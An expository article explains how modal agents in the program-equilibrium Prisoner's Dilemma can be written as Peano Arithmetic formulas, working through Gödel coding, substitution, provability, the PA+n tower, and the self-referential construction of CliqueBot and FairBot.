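# Modal agents as formulas of Peano Arithmetic: how a decision can be written as an arithmetical formula

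## Why write a player as a formula of arithmetic?

A modal agent is a player in a game whose move depends only on which statements about its opponent have proofs. Such a player can be written as a formula of Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axiomatic theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Replacing the formula's one free variable with a code number for the opponent gives a statement about numbers. The player cooperates if the statement is true and defects if it is false. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced modal agents to study that game when each player can read the other's source code.

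### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the payoffs below, where the first number in each cell is Row's and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
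| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is one unit better either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and the same holds for Column. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Any four payoffs in the same order produce the same dilemma.

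Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966 that rational players should cooperate instead. Two fully rational players in the same situation, each aware that the other is rational, should reach the same conclusion. They will therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and mutual cooperation is better for both. This argument is hard to assess because game theory has not defined "rational" for games of this kind. Howard therefore replaced the people with computer programs, and each player's knowledge that the other is rational with access to the other's program.

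The idea of giving players this access came from Ken Binmore, who supposed in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) that play between Turing machines (idealised computers) could begin with an exchange of Gödel numbers, here natural numbers that code the texts of the machines' programs. Binmore still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, but Howard showed that the exchange makes a difference. His program, which later authors call CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. He imagined a tournament with five copies of this program and five programs that always defect, in which each player meets every other player once. Each unconditional defector scores 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each copy of CliqueBot scores 2 points in each of its four games against other copies and 1 point in each of its five games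 against defectors, for a total of 13. R. P. McAfee had found the same result independently in an unpublished 1984 paper.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) turned this into a general theory. Each player submits a program, a computer runs the programs with access to one another's texts, and the outputs are the moves. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player could get more by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two copies of the self-recognising program form such an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because anyone who submits something else faces defection and gets at most 1 instead of 2. Tennenholtz also proved that the same device works in many other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, players can reach in program equilibrium any pair of expected payoffs that some pair of strategies produces,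 as long as each player gets at least 1.

Row still does better by defecting against any fixed move by Column, so the dominance argument remains valid. But it holds Column's move fixed, and when programs read each other, a player may change the opponent's move by submitting a different program.

### Two difficulties with programs

Comparing texts is a fragile basis for cooperation. Howard observed that a few extra spaces in one line are enough to make two self-recognising programs defect against each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the two original solutions would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee gave his as a formula of recursion theory. A better player would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent is written. It could find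 this out by running the opponent's program or by proving something about it, but both methods have problems.

Program A can try to predict program B by running it, with A's text as B's input. If B works in the same way, its first step is to run A, whose first step is to run B, and no run ever finishes. Howard proposed limiting the simulation to N steps. A program would copy its opponent's move if one had appeared by then, and defect otherwise. This gives a hierarchy with no top, in which programs with a large N can predict programs with a small one. But two programs with the same N both defect, because each needs more than N steps to simulate N steps of the other and so runs out of time.

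Randomness can also prevent endless simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs with the same ε meet, each call has a chance ε of ending the chain, so if ε is one tenth, the chain lasts about ten calls on average. This solution requires the players to randomise, and it dates from 2019, some years after the formulas.

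One could also skip the computation and look directly for pairs of moves that fit both players' rules. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, took an approach of this kind. But Barasz and colleagues point out that there are often several such pairs, or none. If both players follow the rule "cooperate exactly if the other cooperates", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If one of them switches to "cooperate exactly if the other defects", no pair fits.

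A program could instead search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. A proof can show what the opponent does without running it, which avoids the chain of nested simulations. But a search through all possible proofs never ends if the proof does not exist, and no general method can determine in advance whether a statement has a proof. For this reason, as Oesterheld notes, a player with an unlimited proof search is not a computer program in the usual sense. To make it one, its author has to limit the search, for instance to proofs of at most a million characters.

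With the limit in place, the length of every proof matters. Suppose two such programs meet, each with a limit of k characters. The first cooperates only if there is a proof of at most k characters about the second, and the second's move depends on whether there is such a proof about the first. The obvious way to establish what the second program does is to check every text of that length, but a proof that writes out all these checks is far longer than k characters. A shorter proof needs a cleverer argument, and someone must then show that it is short enough. Barasz and colleagues describe proofs about programs that call on each other as "difficult and untidy" for this reason. Logicians have since worked out much of the bounded theory, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts it into Lean, a language in which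 a computer checks every step of a proof. Keeping track of proof lengths is still hard, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem finding an explicit value of k above which two copies of such a program cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues avoided the bookkeeping by no longer requiring a player to compute its move. Whether a proof exists is a fact about finite strings of symbols, and a suitable coding turns it into a fact about numbers. This fact does not depend on anyone completing the search. A formula of arithmetic can express it directly, with no limit on proof length and no running time. LaVictoire and colleagues remark that a formula of arithmetic can represent any program, so the change excludes none, and they describe their players' unlimited computing power as a conceptual simplification. Barasz and colleagues call the change from programs to formulas a "bait-and-switch",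 but defend it on the ground that their logical tools have versions for proofs of limited length.

### The language of Peano Arithmetic

The language of PA has few symbols. For arithmetic it has 0, S (the next number after), +, × and =. Variables such as x and y stand for numbers. The logical signs are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then), ∀ (for every number) and ∃ (there is a number), and brackets group the parts of a formula. The only digit is 0, so 1 is written S0, 2 is written SS0, and so on.

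A formula is a string of these symbols that obeys the grammar of the language. One example is

∃y (x = y + y),

which expresses that x is even. The quantifier ∃ governs the variable y, but nothing governs x, and logicians call such a variable free. A formula with a free variable is neither true nor false as it stands. Pollard (2014), in *A Mathematical Prelude to the Philosophy of Mathematics*, compares it to "He was smart", which has no truth value until the context supplies a person, in contrast to "Kurt Gödel was smart". A formula with no free variable is a sentence. Putting SSSS0 in place of x gives the sentence ∃y (SSSS0 = y + y), which is true, since 4 is 2 plus 2. Putting in SSS0 gives a false one.

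A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic. The axioms include basic facts about S, + and ×, among them x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). These two are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the second axiom, with S0 for x and 0 for y.
2. S0 + 0 = S0, from the first axiom, with S0 for x.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, by using line 2 to replace S0 + 0 in line 1.

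The remaining axioms are those of induction. If 0 has some property, and the next number after any number with the property has it too, then every number has it. Induction lets a finite proof cover infinitely many cases. For example, to prove that every number is either even or one more than an even number, one checks 0 and then shows that if the claim holds for a number, it holds for the next. There is a separate induction axiom for every property that a formula can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms. A mechanical procedure can still determine whether a given string is one of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. A computer can therefore check any proposed proof line by line.

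Truth is different from proof. A sentence is true if it holds in the standard model of arithmetic, which is the ordinary sequence 0, 1, 2, … with ordinary addition and multiplication. Every sentence is either true or false, and the negation of a false sentence is true. We have to specify the standard model because the axioms of PA also hold in non-standard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers plus further elements that come after every one of them. Some sentences are true in the standard model but false in a non-standard one.

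A theory is sound if every sentence that it proves is true. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound, since its axioms hold of the ordinary numbers and its rules lead from truths only to truths. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, there are true sentences of arithmetic that it does not prove. One of them expresses the consistency of PA itself, in the form "no number codes a PA-proof of 0 = S0". If PA is sound, this sentence is true, since otherwise some number would code such a proof and PA would prove a falsehood. PA then proves neither the sentence, by Gödel's second theorem, nor its negation, which is false. So although every sentence is either true or false, PA may prove it, disprove it or do neither. Which sentences are left undecided depends on the theory, and adding the consistency sentence to PA as a new axiom gives a theory that proves it in one line.

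### A player, a match and a move

Barasz and colleagues define a player as a formula X with one free variable. A chosen coding gives each formula its own Gödel number. Substituting the Gödel number of a player Y for the free variable of X gives a sentence, X(Y). X cooperates with Y if this sentence is true in the standard model and defects if it is false. The sentence Y(X) determines Y's move in the same way, and the two truth values together determine the payoffs. For example, if X(Y) is true and Y(X) is false, X gets 0 and Y gets 3. The formula x = x is true of every number, so as a player it always cooperates, and its negation always defects. The formula for "x is even" is also a player, though hardly a sensible one, since it cooperates only with opponents whose Gödel numbers are even.

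Because every sentence of arithmetic is true or false, every match has a result, and no search has to finish first. But PA may be unable to prove what the result is. For example, if PA is consistent, the player defined by the formula "x = x and PA is consistent" cooperates with every opponent, but PA cannot prove that it cooperates with any of them.

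## How does one formula read another?

Sentences of arithmetic are only about numbers, so a player can respond to its opponent only if a number represents the opponent's formula. A Gödel numbering assigns each formula a number by a mechanical procedure, and another mechanical procedure recovers the formula from its number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through the method Gödel used. Each symbol gets its own number, for example 1 for the symbol 0 and 5 for the equals sign. The numbers of a formula's symbols, in order, become the exponents of the successive primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. The formula 0 = 0 gives the exponents 1, 5 and 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, anyone can recover the formula from 2430.

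The language of PA has symbols for addition and multiplication but none for exponentiation, so a coding that uses only sums and products is easier to express. Such a coding also keeps the first few codes small.

### A small coding

The coding below combines two numbers into one by the rule

⟨a, b⟩ = (a + b)² + b,

which Duclaux and colleagues also use in their Lean formalization. For example, ⟨1, 5⟩ = 6² + 5 = 41.

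Different pairs always give different numbers. Let s = a + b, so that the value is s² + b. Since b is at most s, the value lies between s² and s² + s, which is less than the next square, s² + 2s + 1. The largest square that does not exceed the value is therefore s². This determines s, then b as the remainder, then a as s − b. For 41, the largest square is 36, so s = 6, b = 5 and a = 1. Some numbers are not the value of any pair. The first is 3, which is 1² + 2 and would need s = 1 and b = 2, but b cannot exceed s.

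Every expression gets a code of the form ⟨tag, content⟩ + 1. The tag marks the kind of expression, and the content is built from the codes of the expression's parts. In the right-hand column, s, t, v and A stand for the codes of those parts.

| Expression | Code |
| --- | --- |
| the variable x | ⟨0, 0⟩ + 1 = 1 |
| the variable y | ⟨0, 1⟩ + 1 = 3 |
| s = t | ⟨1, ⟨s, t⟩⟩ + 1 |
| ¬A | ⟨2, A⟩ + 1 |
| 0 | ⟨3, 0⟩ + 1 = 10 |
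| Ss | ⟨4, s⟩ + 1 |
| s + t | ⟨5, ⟨s, t⟩⟩ + 1 |
| ∃v A | ⟨7, ⟨v, A⟩⟩ + 1 |

Multiplication can have the tag 6, and the remaining logical signs can have the tags from 8 upwards. Adding 1 at the end means that 0 codes nothing.

The formula x = x is one way to write CooperateBot, the player that always cooperates. Both sides of the equation have code 1, and ⟨1, 1⟩ = 2² + 1 = 5. Then ⟨1, 5⟩ = 41, and adding 1 gives the formula's code, 42. The formula's negation, ¬(x = x), is DefectBot, the player that always defects. Since ⟨2, 42⟩ = 44² + 42 = 1978, the code of DefectBot is 1979.

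Decoding reverses the steps. Subtracting 1 from 1979 leaves 1978, which is 44² + 42, so the pair is ⟨2, 42⟩ and the formula is the negation of whatever 42 codes. Subtracting 1 from 42 leaves 41, which is ⟨1, 5⟩, so 42 codes an equation. Finally, 5 is ⟨1, 1⟩, so both sides of the equation are x.

O'Connor (2005), in *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, built his codes in much the same way, with a number for each kind of expression and a slightly different pairing function. He wanted a proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that a computer could check, and by using pairing he avoided having to prove theorems about prime factorisation.

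### Playing a match

A formula can contain only a string of symbols that denotes the number 1979, not the number itself. The standard string is the numeral, which for 1979 is the symbol 0 with 1979 copies of S in front. Logicians usually write a number and its numeral the same way. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026), for instance, explicitly adopts this convention for readability. Likewise, "1979 = 1979" below is short for an equation with 1979 copies of S on each side.

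The sentence X(Y) is formed by replacing every free occurrence of the variable in X with the numeral for the code of Y. A match between X and Y consists of two sentences, X(Y) for X's move and Y(X) for Y's.

In the match between CooperateBot and DefectBot, CooperateBot's formula is x = x and DefectBot's code is 1979, so CooperateBot(DefectBot) is the sentence 1979 = 1979. This sentence is true, so CooperateBot cooperates. DefectBot's formula is ¬(x = x) and CooperateBot's code is 42, so DefectBot(CooperateBot) is the sentence ¬(42 = 42). This sentence is false, so DefectBot defects. With the payoffs given earlier, CooperateBot gets 0 and DefectBot gets 3.

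Neither sentence refers to the other, and substituting a code into one does not require evaluating the other first. This rules out the endless chain of simulations that can arise when two programs simulate each other. PA also proves every equation between a term and itself, so, as Barasz and colleagues note, it proves that CooperateBot cooperates with each opponent and that DefectBot defects against each.

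Barasz and colleagues allow an agent to have at most one free variable. A formula with no free variables is already a sentence, so substitution leaves it unchanged and it makes the same move in every match. For example, 0 = 0 always cooperates and 0 = S0 always defects. A formula with two free variables would still have one after the substitution, so it would have no truth value.

### A player that reads syntax

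CooperateBot and DefectBot contain the variable x, but their moves do not depend on it. The formula ∃y (x = y + y), which means "x is even", is a player whose move does depend on x. Against CooperateBot it becomes ∃y (42 = y + y), which is true because 42 = 21 + 21, so it cooperates. Against DefectBot it becomes ∃y (1979 = y + y), which is false, so it defects.

So far this looks like good judgment, since the player has cooperated with the cooperator and defected against the defector. But the result comes from how the two opponents are written. DefectBot could equally well be the formula x = Sx, which is false of every number because no number is its own successor. The code of Sx is ⟨4, 1⟩ + 1 = 27, and ⟨1, 27⟩ = 811, so the code of x = Sx is ⟨1, 811⟩ + 1 = 660,156. This is even, and the player cooperates with a formula that always defects. The negation, ¬(x = Sx), is true of every number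 and so always cooperates, but its code is odd. These four opponents produce all four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Opponent | Code | Opponent's move | Move of "x is even" | Payoffs ("x is even", opponent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = x | 42 | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 |
| ¬(x = x) | 1979 | defects | defects | 1, 1 |
| x = Sx | 660,156 | defects | cooperates | 0, 3 |
| ¬(x = Sx) | 435,809,245,121 | cooperates | defects | 3, 0 |

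The pattern arises because the parity of a code depends only on its tag. A code with tag t and content p equals (t + p)² + p + 1. A square is even exactly when its root is, so the code has the same parity as t + p + p + 1, and hence as t + 1. It is therefore even exactly when the tag is odd. Equations have tag 1 and negations have tag 2, so "x is even" cooperates with every equation and defects against every negation, whatever they express.

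The rule also determines what this player does against a copy of itself. Its code has 53 digits, but we can tell that it is even because the formula's outermost sign, ∃, has tag 7. The two copies therefore cooperate. If ∃ had tag 8 instead, they would defect, so the result here depends on an arbitrary choice of numbering.

A formula can also single out one opponent by its code. The player ¬(x = 42) defects against the formula x = x, whose code is 42, and cooperates with every other opponent. These include ¬¬(x = x), which always makes the same move as x = x but has the code 3,926,341. Barasz and colleagues remark that an agent can reward or punish any feature of its opponent's code.

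### The game of choosing formulas

Defining matches creates a new game in which each player chooses one of infinitely many formulas instead of a move.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when the players choose formulas instead of moves. If both choose DefectBot, neither can gain by switching, because DefectBot defects whatever code it receives, and any other formula gets at most 1 against it. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the two programs that always make those moves are an equilibrium of the game between programs.

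Two copies of CooperateBot are not an equilibrium, since either player could switch to DefectBot and get 3 instead of 2. Two copies of "x is even" also cooperate, but they are not an equilibrium either. A player who switches to ¬(x = x) gains nothing, because the other player then defects, but a player who switches to x = Sx gets 3. To keep the cooperation stable, a formula has to respond to every opponent that would defect against it, however that opponent is written.

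No formula does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues show this with a grudge of the kind just described. Let X be any formula, with code n. The player ¬(x = n) defects only against X, so X gets at most 1 from it. Infinitely many formulas other than X always defect, and each of them gets 3 from the same opponent. Some formulas could still be better than others against the opponents they are likely to meet.

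### Substitution as a calculation

A player that reads only its opponent's syntax needs just the opponent's code, but a formula that responds to the opponent's behaviour has to refer to a sentence such as Y(X), which has its own code. The function sub gives that code. If a is the code of a formula with one free variable and b is a number, then sub(a, b) is the code of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable with the numeral for b. So if a is the code of Y and b is the code of X, sub(a, b) is the code of Y(X).

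Computing sub takes two stages. The first finds the code of the numeral for b. It starts with 10, the code of the symbol 0, and applies the rule for S a total of b times. Each application turns the code k of one numeral into ⟨4, k⟩ + 1, the code of the next, so the numerals for 0, 1 and 2 have codes 10, 207 and 44,729.

The second stage takes the formula apart, replaces the code of its free variable with the code of the numeral, and puts the formula back together. Take sub(1979, 0), which puts 0 into DefectBot's formula:

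1. 1979 decodes as the negation of 42, and 42 as an equation with x on both sides.
2. The code of x is 1. Replacing it with 10 on both sides gives ⟨10, 10⟩ = 410, and the equation 0 = 0 gets the code ⟨1, 410⟩ + 1 = 169,332.
3. The negation of this equation has the code ⟨2, 169,332⟩ + 1 = 28,674,172,889.

So sub(42, 0) is 169,332 and sub(1979, 0) is 28,674,172,889. The substitution replaces only free occurrences of a variable, so occurrences bound by a quantifier stay as they are.

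O'Connor had a harder task because he allowed substitution of any term. A term may contain variables, which a quantifier in the formula could accidentally govern, so he sometimes had to rename variables first. This made it "very difficult" to prove that the procedure is an ordinary calculation on codes. The problem does not arise when one player's code is substituted into another's formula, because the code is written as a numeral and numerals contain no variables.

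The values of sub grow very quickly. Each extra S roughly doubles the number of digits in a numeral's code, so the code of the numeral for 42 has about five trillion digits. The sentence 42 = 42, which is CooperateBot's move against itself, has an even longer code. O'Connor suspected that the unprovable sentence from his own proof would be far too large to print for the same reason. Duclaux and colleagues, who need short proofs, write numbers in binary. Binary is unnecessary for a player that is only a formula, because the truth of a sentence does not depend on whether anyone could write out its code.

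### Why PA can express and prove the values of sub

Some operations on formulas are simple arithmetic on their codes. If a formula has code x, its negation has code (x + 2)² + x + 1. Using only addition and multiplication, PA can express that z is the code of the negation of the formula with code x as z = (x + 2) × (x + 2) + x + 1. Substitution is harder because the number of steps depends on the formula and on the numeral. PA has no instruction to repeat a step, but it can express that there is a list of intermediate results in which each entry follows correctly from earlier ones.

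For this it needs a way to describe lists of any length with a fixed number of variables. Gödel's β-function does it with remainders. Two numbers c and d code the list whose entries are the remainders when c is divided by 1 + d, 1 + 2d, 1 + 3d and so on. If c is 23 and d is 2, the divisors are 3, 5 and 7, and the list is 2, 3, 2. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that suitable numbers c and d exist for every finite list. Remainders are easy to express in PA, since r is the remainder of c on division by m exactly when

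∃q (c = (q × m) + r) ∧ ∃z (r + Sz = m).

The second half ensures that r is less than m.

With lists available, "k is the code of the numeral for n" can be written as "there is a list that starts with 10, in which each later entry follows from the one before by the rule for S, and entry n, counting from 0, is k." The formula for sub also needs a second list, which pairs each part of the formula being substituted into with what that part becomes. For sub(1979, 0), the second list records that 1 becomes 10, 42 becomes 169,332, and 1979 becomes 28,674,172,889. The result is a formula Sub(x, y, z) that is true exactly when sub(x, y) = z.

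PA can also prove each value. To prove that sub(42, 0) is 169,332, it is enough to give the numbers that code the right lists and check every entry, by steps like those in the proof that 1 + 1 = 2. PA can also prove that no other number is the value, because the entries of a correct list are forced one after another. So whenever sub(a, b) = c, PA proves

∀z (Sub(a, b, z) ↔ z = c),

where ↔ means "if and only if", and a, b and c stand for numerals.

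The same holds for every computable function. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) uses this fact to turn any computable property of formulas or proofs into a formula of PA. Individual values can be proved without induction, as O'Connor did for all primitive recursive functions in a theory of nine axioms. These are roughly the functions that a program can compute when the number of rounds in each loop is fixed before the loop begins. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) proves that checking whether a number is the code of a formula is primitive recursive.

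### Numbers that code no formula

Most numbers do not code a formula. In the small coding, 3 codes the variable y, which is only part of a formula. The number 4 codes nothing, because no pair has the value 4 − 1 = 3. The smallest number that codes a formula is 42.

A player's formula is true or false of every number, including numbers that code no opponent. The sentence 4 = 4 is true, so CooperateBot's formula is true of 4, and the formula "x is even" is also true of 4. No opponent has the code 4, so these truth values are not moves in any match. The function sub needs a value for such inputs if it is to be defined everywhere, and by convention that value can be 0. Duclaux and colleagues likewise give one of their functions on codes a fixed default for numbers that code no program. A formula can also include the condition that x codes a formula with at most one free variable, which makes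 it false of all other numbers. Real opponents meet this condition, so adding it doesn't change any player's move.

With sub in the language, a player can refer to matches other than its own. If the opponent's code is x, then sub(x, 1979) is the code of the sentence that determines the opponent's move against DefectBot. A formula that makes use of this sentence has the form

∃z (Sub(x, 1979, z) ∧ …),

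where the dots stand for a condition on z.

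## How can a formula search for proofs and refer to itself?

The dots in the last formula can stand for any property of codes that PA can express. Modal agents use the property of having a proof. FairBot, for example, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Writing FairBot as a formula requires a way to express "there is a proof" in arithmetic and a way for the formula to refer to its own code.

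### From proofs to numbers

A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, so its code has to combine the codes of its lines. In the small coding, the empty list can have code 0, and adding a line with code a to a list with code q can give ⟨a, q⟩ + 1. The sentence 0 = 0 has code 169,332, so the list containing only this sentence has code 169,332² + 1 = 28,673,326,225. If every equation between a term and itself is a logical axiom, this one-line list is a proof.

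Let Proof(p, s) mean that p codes a PA-proof whose last line has code s. A program can check this for any two given numbers. It decodes p into lines, compares the code of the last line with s, and checks that each line is either an axiom, which it can recognise by its form, or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic. For example, one rule allows a line B if A and A → B both appear above it.

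All of these checks are calculations on codes. In the numbering used by the *Godels Incompleteness Theorems Worksheet*, for example, a formula begins with ¬ exactly when its code is divisible by 2 but not by 4. Checking a proof takes many more steps, but it always ends. The relation is therefore computable, and PA can express it by a formula, as it can with sub. For any two numbers p and s, PA proves Proof(p, s) if it is true and ¬Proof(p, s) if it is false.

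The provability predicate puts a quantifier in front, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out:

Prov(s) = ∃p Proof(p, s).

Prov(169,332) is true because 28,673,326,225 is a suitable p. Prov(s) is true exactly when a proof exists, however long.

The quantifier affects what PA can prove. If a sentence has a proof, PA can check the code of that proof and conclude that Prov holds for the sentence. If a sentence with code s has no proof, PA can refute each of Proof(0, s), Proof(1, s), Proof(2, s) and so on by a separate calculation, but these infinitely many calculations do not combine into one finite proof that no number codes a proof of the sentence. Luo and Xu (2026) point out in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* that Prov can hold in a non-standard model for a sentence that has no proof. The "proof code" is then an extra element that comes after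 all the ordinary numbers and does not code any finite list of formulas.

### "PA proves S" and □S

Logicians write □S for Prov with the numeral for the code of the sentence S in it, so □(0 = 0) is short for Prov(169,332). The sign ⊥ stands for a fixed false sentence. If we choose 0 = S0, whose code is 2,237,053,506, then ¬□⊥, or ¬Prov(2,237,053,506), expresses the consistency of PA.

The statement "PA proves S", written PA ⊢ S, is about PA, while □S is a sentence in the language of PA that PA may or may not prove. The sentence □S is true in the standard model exactly when PA proves S, but the two behave differently under negation. Duclaux and colleagues warn against confusing three statements: that S has no proof, that ¬S has a proof, and that there is a proof that S has no proof.

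DefectBot illustrates the difference. Its move against CooperateBot is the sentence ¬(42 = 42), and PA proves the negation of that sentence. If PA is consistent, it does not prove the sentence itself, but it also cannot prove that the sentence is unprovable in PA. The explanation depends on three facts about the box, called the derivability conditions.

| | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
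| D1 | If PA proves S, then PA proves that S is provable. | if PA ⊢ S, then PA ⊢ □S |
| D2 | PA proves that if A → B and A are provable, then B is provable. | PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B) |
| D3 | PA proves that if S is provable, then it is provable that S is provable. | PA ⊢ □S → □□S |

D1 holds because a proof of S has some code p, and PA can verify Proof(p, s) by calculation, where s is the code of S. D2 holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A needs only one more line to become a proof of B, and PA can establish this for all proofs by reasoning about lists. D3 is D1 carried out inside PA, which takes much more work because PA has to prove that the verification in D1 would succeed for any proof of S. Martin Löb formulated the three conditions in 1955 as a simpler version of those that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939. Once these conditions are proved, most arguments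 about provability don't need the details of the coding.

D1 does not imply that PA proves S → □S for every S. If PA is sound and S is the sentence that PA is consistent, then S is true and □S is false, so S → □S is false and PA does not prove it. If PA is sound, the converse, □S → S, is true for every S, but PA does not prove every instance. For example, when S is ⊥, the converse is □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the sentence that PA is consistent.

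With D1 and D2 we can now see why PA cannot prove that DefectBot's cooperation is unprovable. Let S be any sentence.

1. PA ⊢ ⊥ → S, because a false sentence implies everything.
2. PA ⊢ □(⊥ → S), by D1.
3. PA ⊢ □⊥ → □S, by D2.
4. PA ⊢ ¬□S → ¬□⊥, by reversing the implication.

If PA proved ¬□S, it would therefore also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent theory. So PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable, because □ places no limit on the length of proofs. When there is a limit, as in the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a failed search can be checked in finitely many steps, so the theory can prove that the search fails, though perhaps only by a proof longer than the limit.

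### The tower PA+n

Some players have to rely on such failures. For instance, a player's move may depend on whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent cooperates only when it has a proof, then it defects when there is no proof, and PA can never prove that there is none. Barasz and colleagues therefore use a sequence of stronger theories. PA+0 is PA itself, and PA+(n+1) adds to PA+n the axiom that PA+n is consistent.

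PA+1 is then PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥. It proves that DefectBot's cooperation is unprovable. Let S be the sentence that DefectBot cooperates with some opponent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it proves S → ⊥. By D1 and D2, it also proves □S → □⊥. PA+1 has the axiom ¬□⊥, so it proves ¬□S. Barasz and colleagues call this difference between PA and PA+1 "essential".

It might seem that a formula about proofs in PA+1 needs a new provability predicate, but the box for PA is enough. PA+1 proves S exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → S. In one direction, if PA proves ¬□⊥ → S, then PA+1 proves it too, and since ¬□⊥ is one of its axioms, it reaches S in one more step. In the other direction, take a proof of S in PA+1 and write "¬□⊥ →" in front of every line. The extra axiom turns into ¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥, which is a truth of logic. Every other line is also provable in PA once one fills in a few steps, and the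 last line is now ¬□⊥ → S. "PA+1 proves S" therefore becomes

□(¬□⊥ → S).

PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥. The consistency of PA+1 is therefore the sentence ¬□□⊥. By D3, □⊥ implies □□⊥, so the new axiom ¬□□⊥ implies the older axiom ¬□⊥ and makes it redundant. PA+2 is therefore PA with the axiom ¬□□⊥, and "PA+2 proves S" is written □(¬□□⊥ → S). In general, the axiom that takes PA+n to PA+(n+1) is ¬□…□⊥ with n + 1 boxes.

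If PA is sound, every theory in the tower is sound, because each new axiom is a true statement about a sound theory. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, none proves its own consistency, so each proves strictly more than the one before.

### How a formula can contain its own code

CliqueBot has to compare its opponent's code with its own. It can't do this with the formula x = k, where k is the code of that same formula, because no such k exists. In the small coding, the numeral for a number n always has a code larger than n, and any formula that contains this numeral has a larger code still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that the usual codings all have this feature.

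A formula can, however, contain a smaller number from which its code can be calculated. *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox* expresses the idea in ordinary language by describing a sentence as the result of replacing a formula's variable with the formula's own name. In arithmetic, the names are numerals. Let n be the code of a formula with two free variables, x and y. Then d(n) is the code of the formula obtained by replacing y with the numeral for n.

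The formula x = y, for example, has code 420. Putting its own code in place of y gives x = 420, so d(420) is the code of x = 420. This new formula contains the code of x = y, but not its own. A formula that refers to its own code can be made by starting with one that applies d to y. If the starting formula has code n, putting n in place of y gives a formula that refers to d(n), which is the code of that new formula.

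Like sub, d is computable, so a formula D(y, z) expresses d(y) = z, and PA proves each value of d. As with sub, we can set d(y) = 0 when y does not code a suitable formula. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) also uses a fixed default value in its version of d.

CliqueBot is built from the formula x = d(y), which is written D(y, x) in the language of PA. If c is the code of this formula, then CliqueBot is the formula x = d(c).

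1. The number c codes x = d(y).
2. By the definition of d, the number d(c) codes the formula that results from putting the numeral for c in place of y.
3. That formula is x = d(c), which is CliqueBot. So d(c) is CliqueBot's code. Call it k.
4. PA proves that k is the only value of d at c.
5. PA therefore proves CliqueBot(x) ↔ x = k.

CliqueBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when the opponent's code is k, and only CliqueBot itself has that code.

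### FairBot

FairBot's own code has to appear inside a statement about proofs. Let θ(x, y) be the formula

Prov(sub(x, d(y))).

PA has no symbols for sub and d, so θ(x, y) written in full is ∃w ∃z (D(y, w) ∧ Sub(x, w, z) ∧ Prov(z)). Let m be the code of θ(x, y), and let FairBot be the formula θ(x, m), whose only free variable is x.

Now let Z be any agent, with code z.

1. Since m codes θ(x, y), the number d(m) codes θ(x, m), which is FairBot. Call this number f. PA proves d(m) = f.
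2. The sentence FairBot(Z) is θ(z, m), which is Prov(sub(z, d(m))).
3. Because PA proves d(m) = f, it proves FairBot(Z) ↔ Prov(sub(z, f)).
4. The number sub(z, f) is the code of the sentence that results from putting FairBot's code into Z. That sentence is Z(FairBot), Z's move against FairBot.
5. PA proves this value of sub as well, so it proves FairBot(Z) ↔ Prov(s), where s is the code of Z(FairBot).

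With the box, the last line becomes

PA ⊢ FairBot(Z) ↔ □Z(FairBot).

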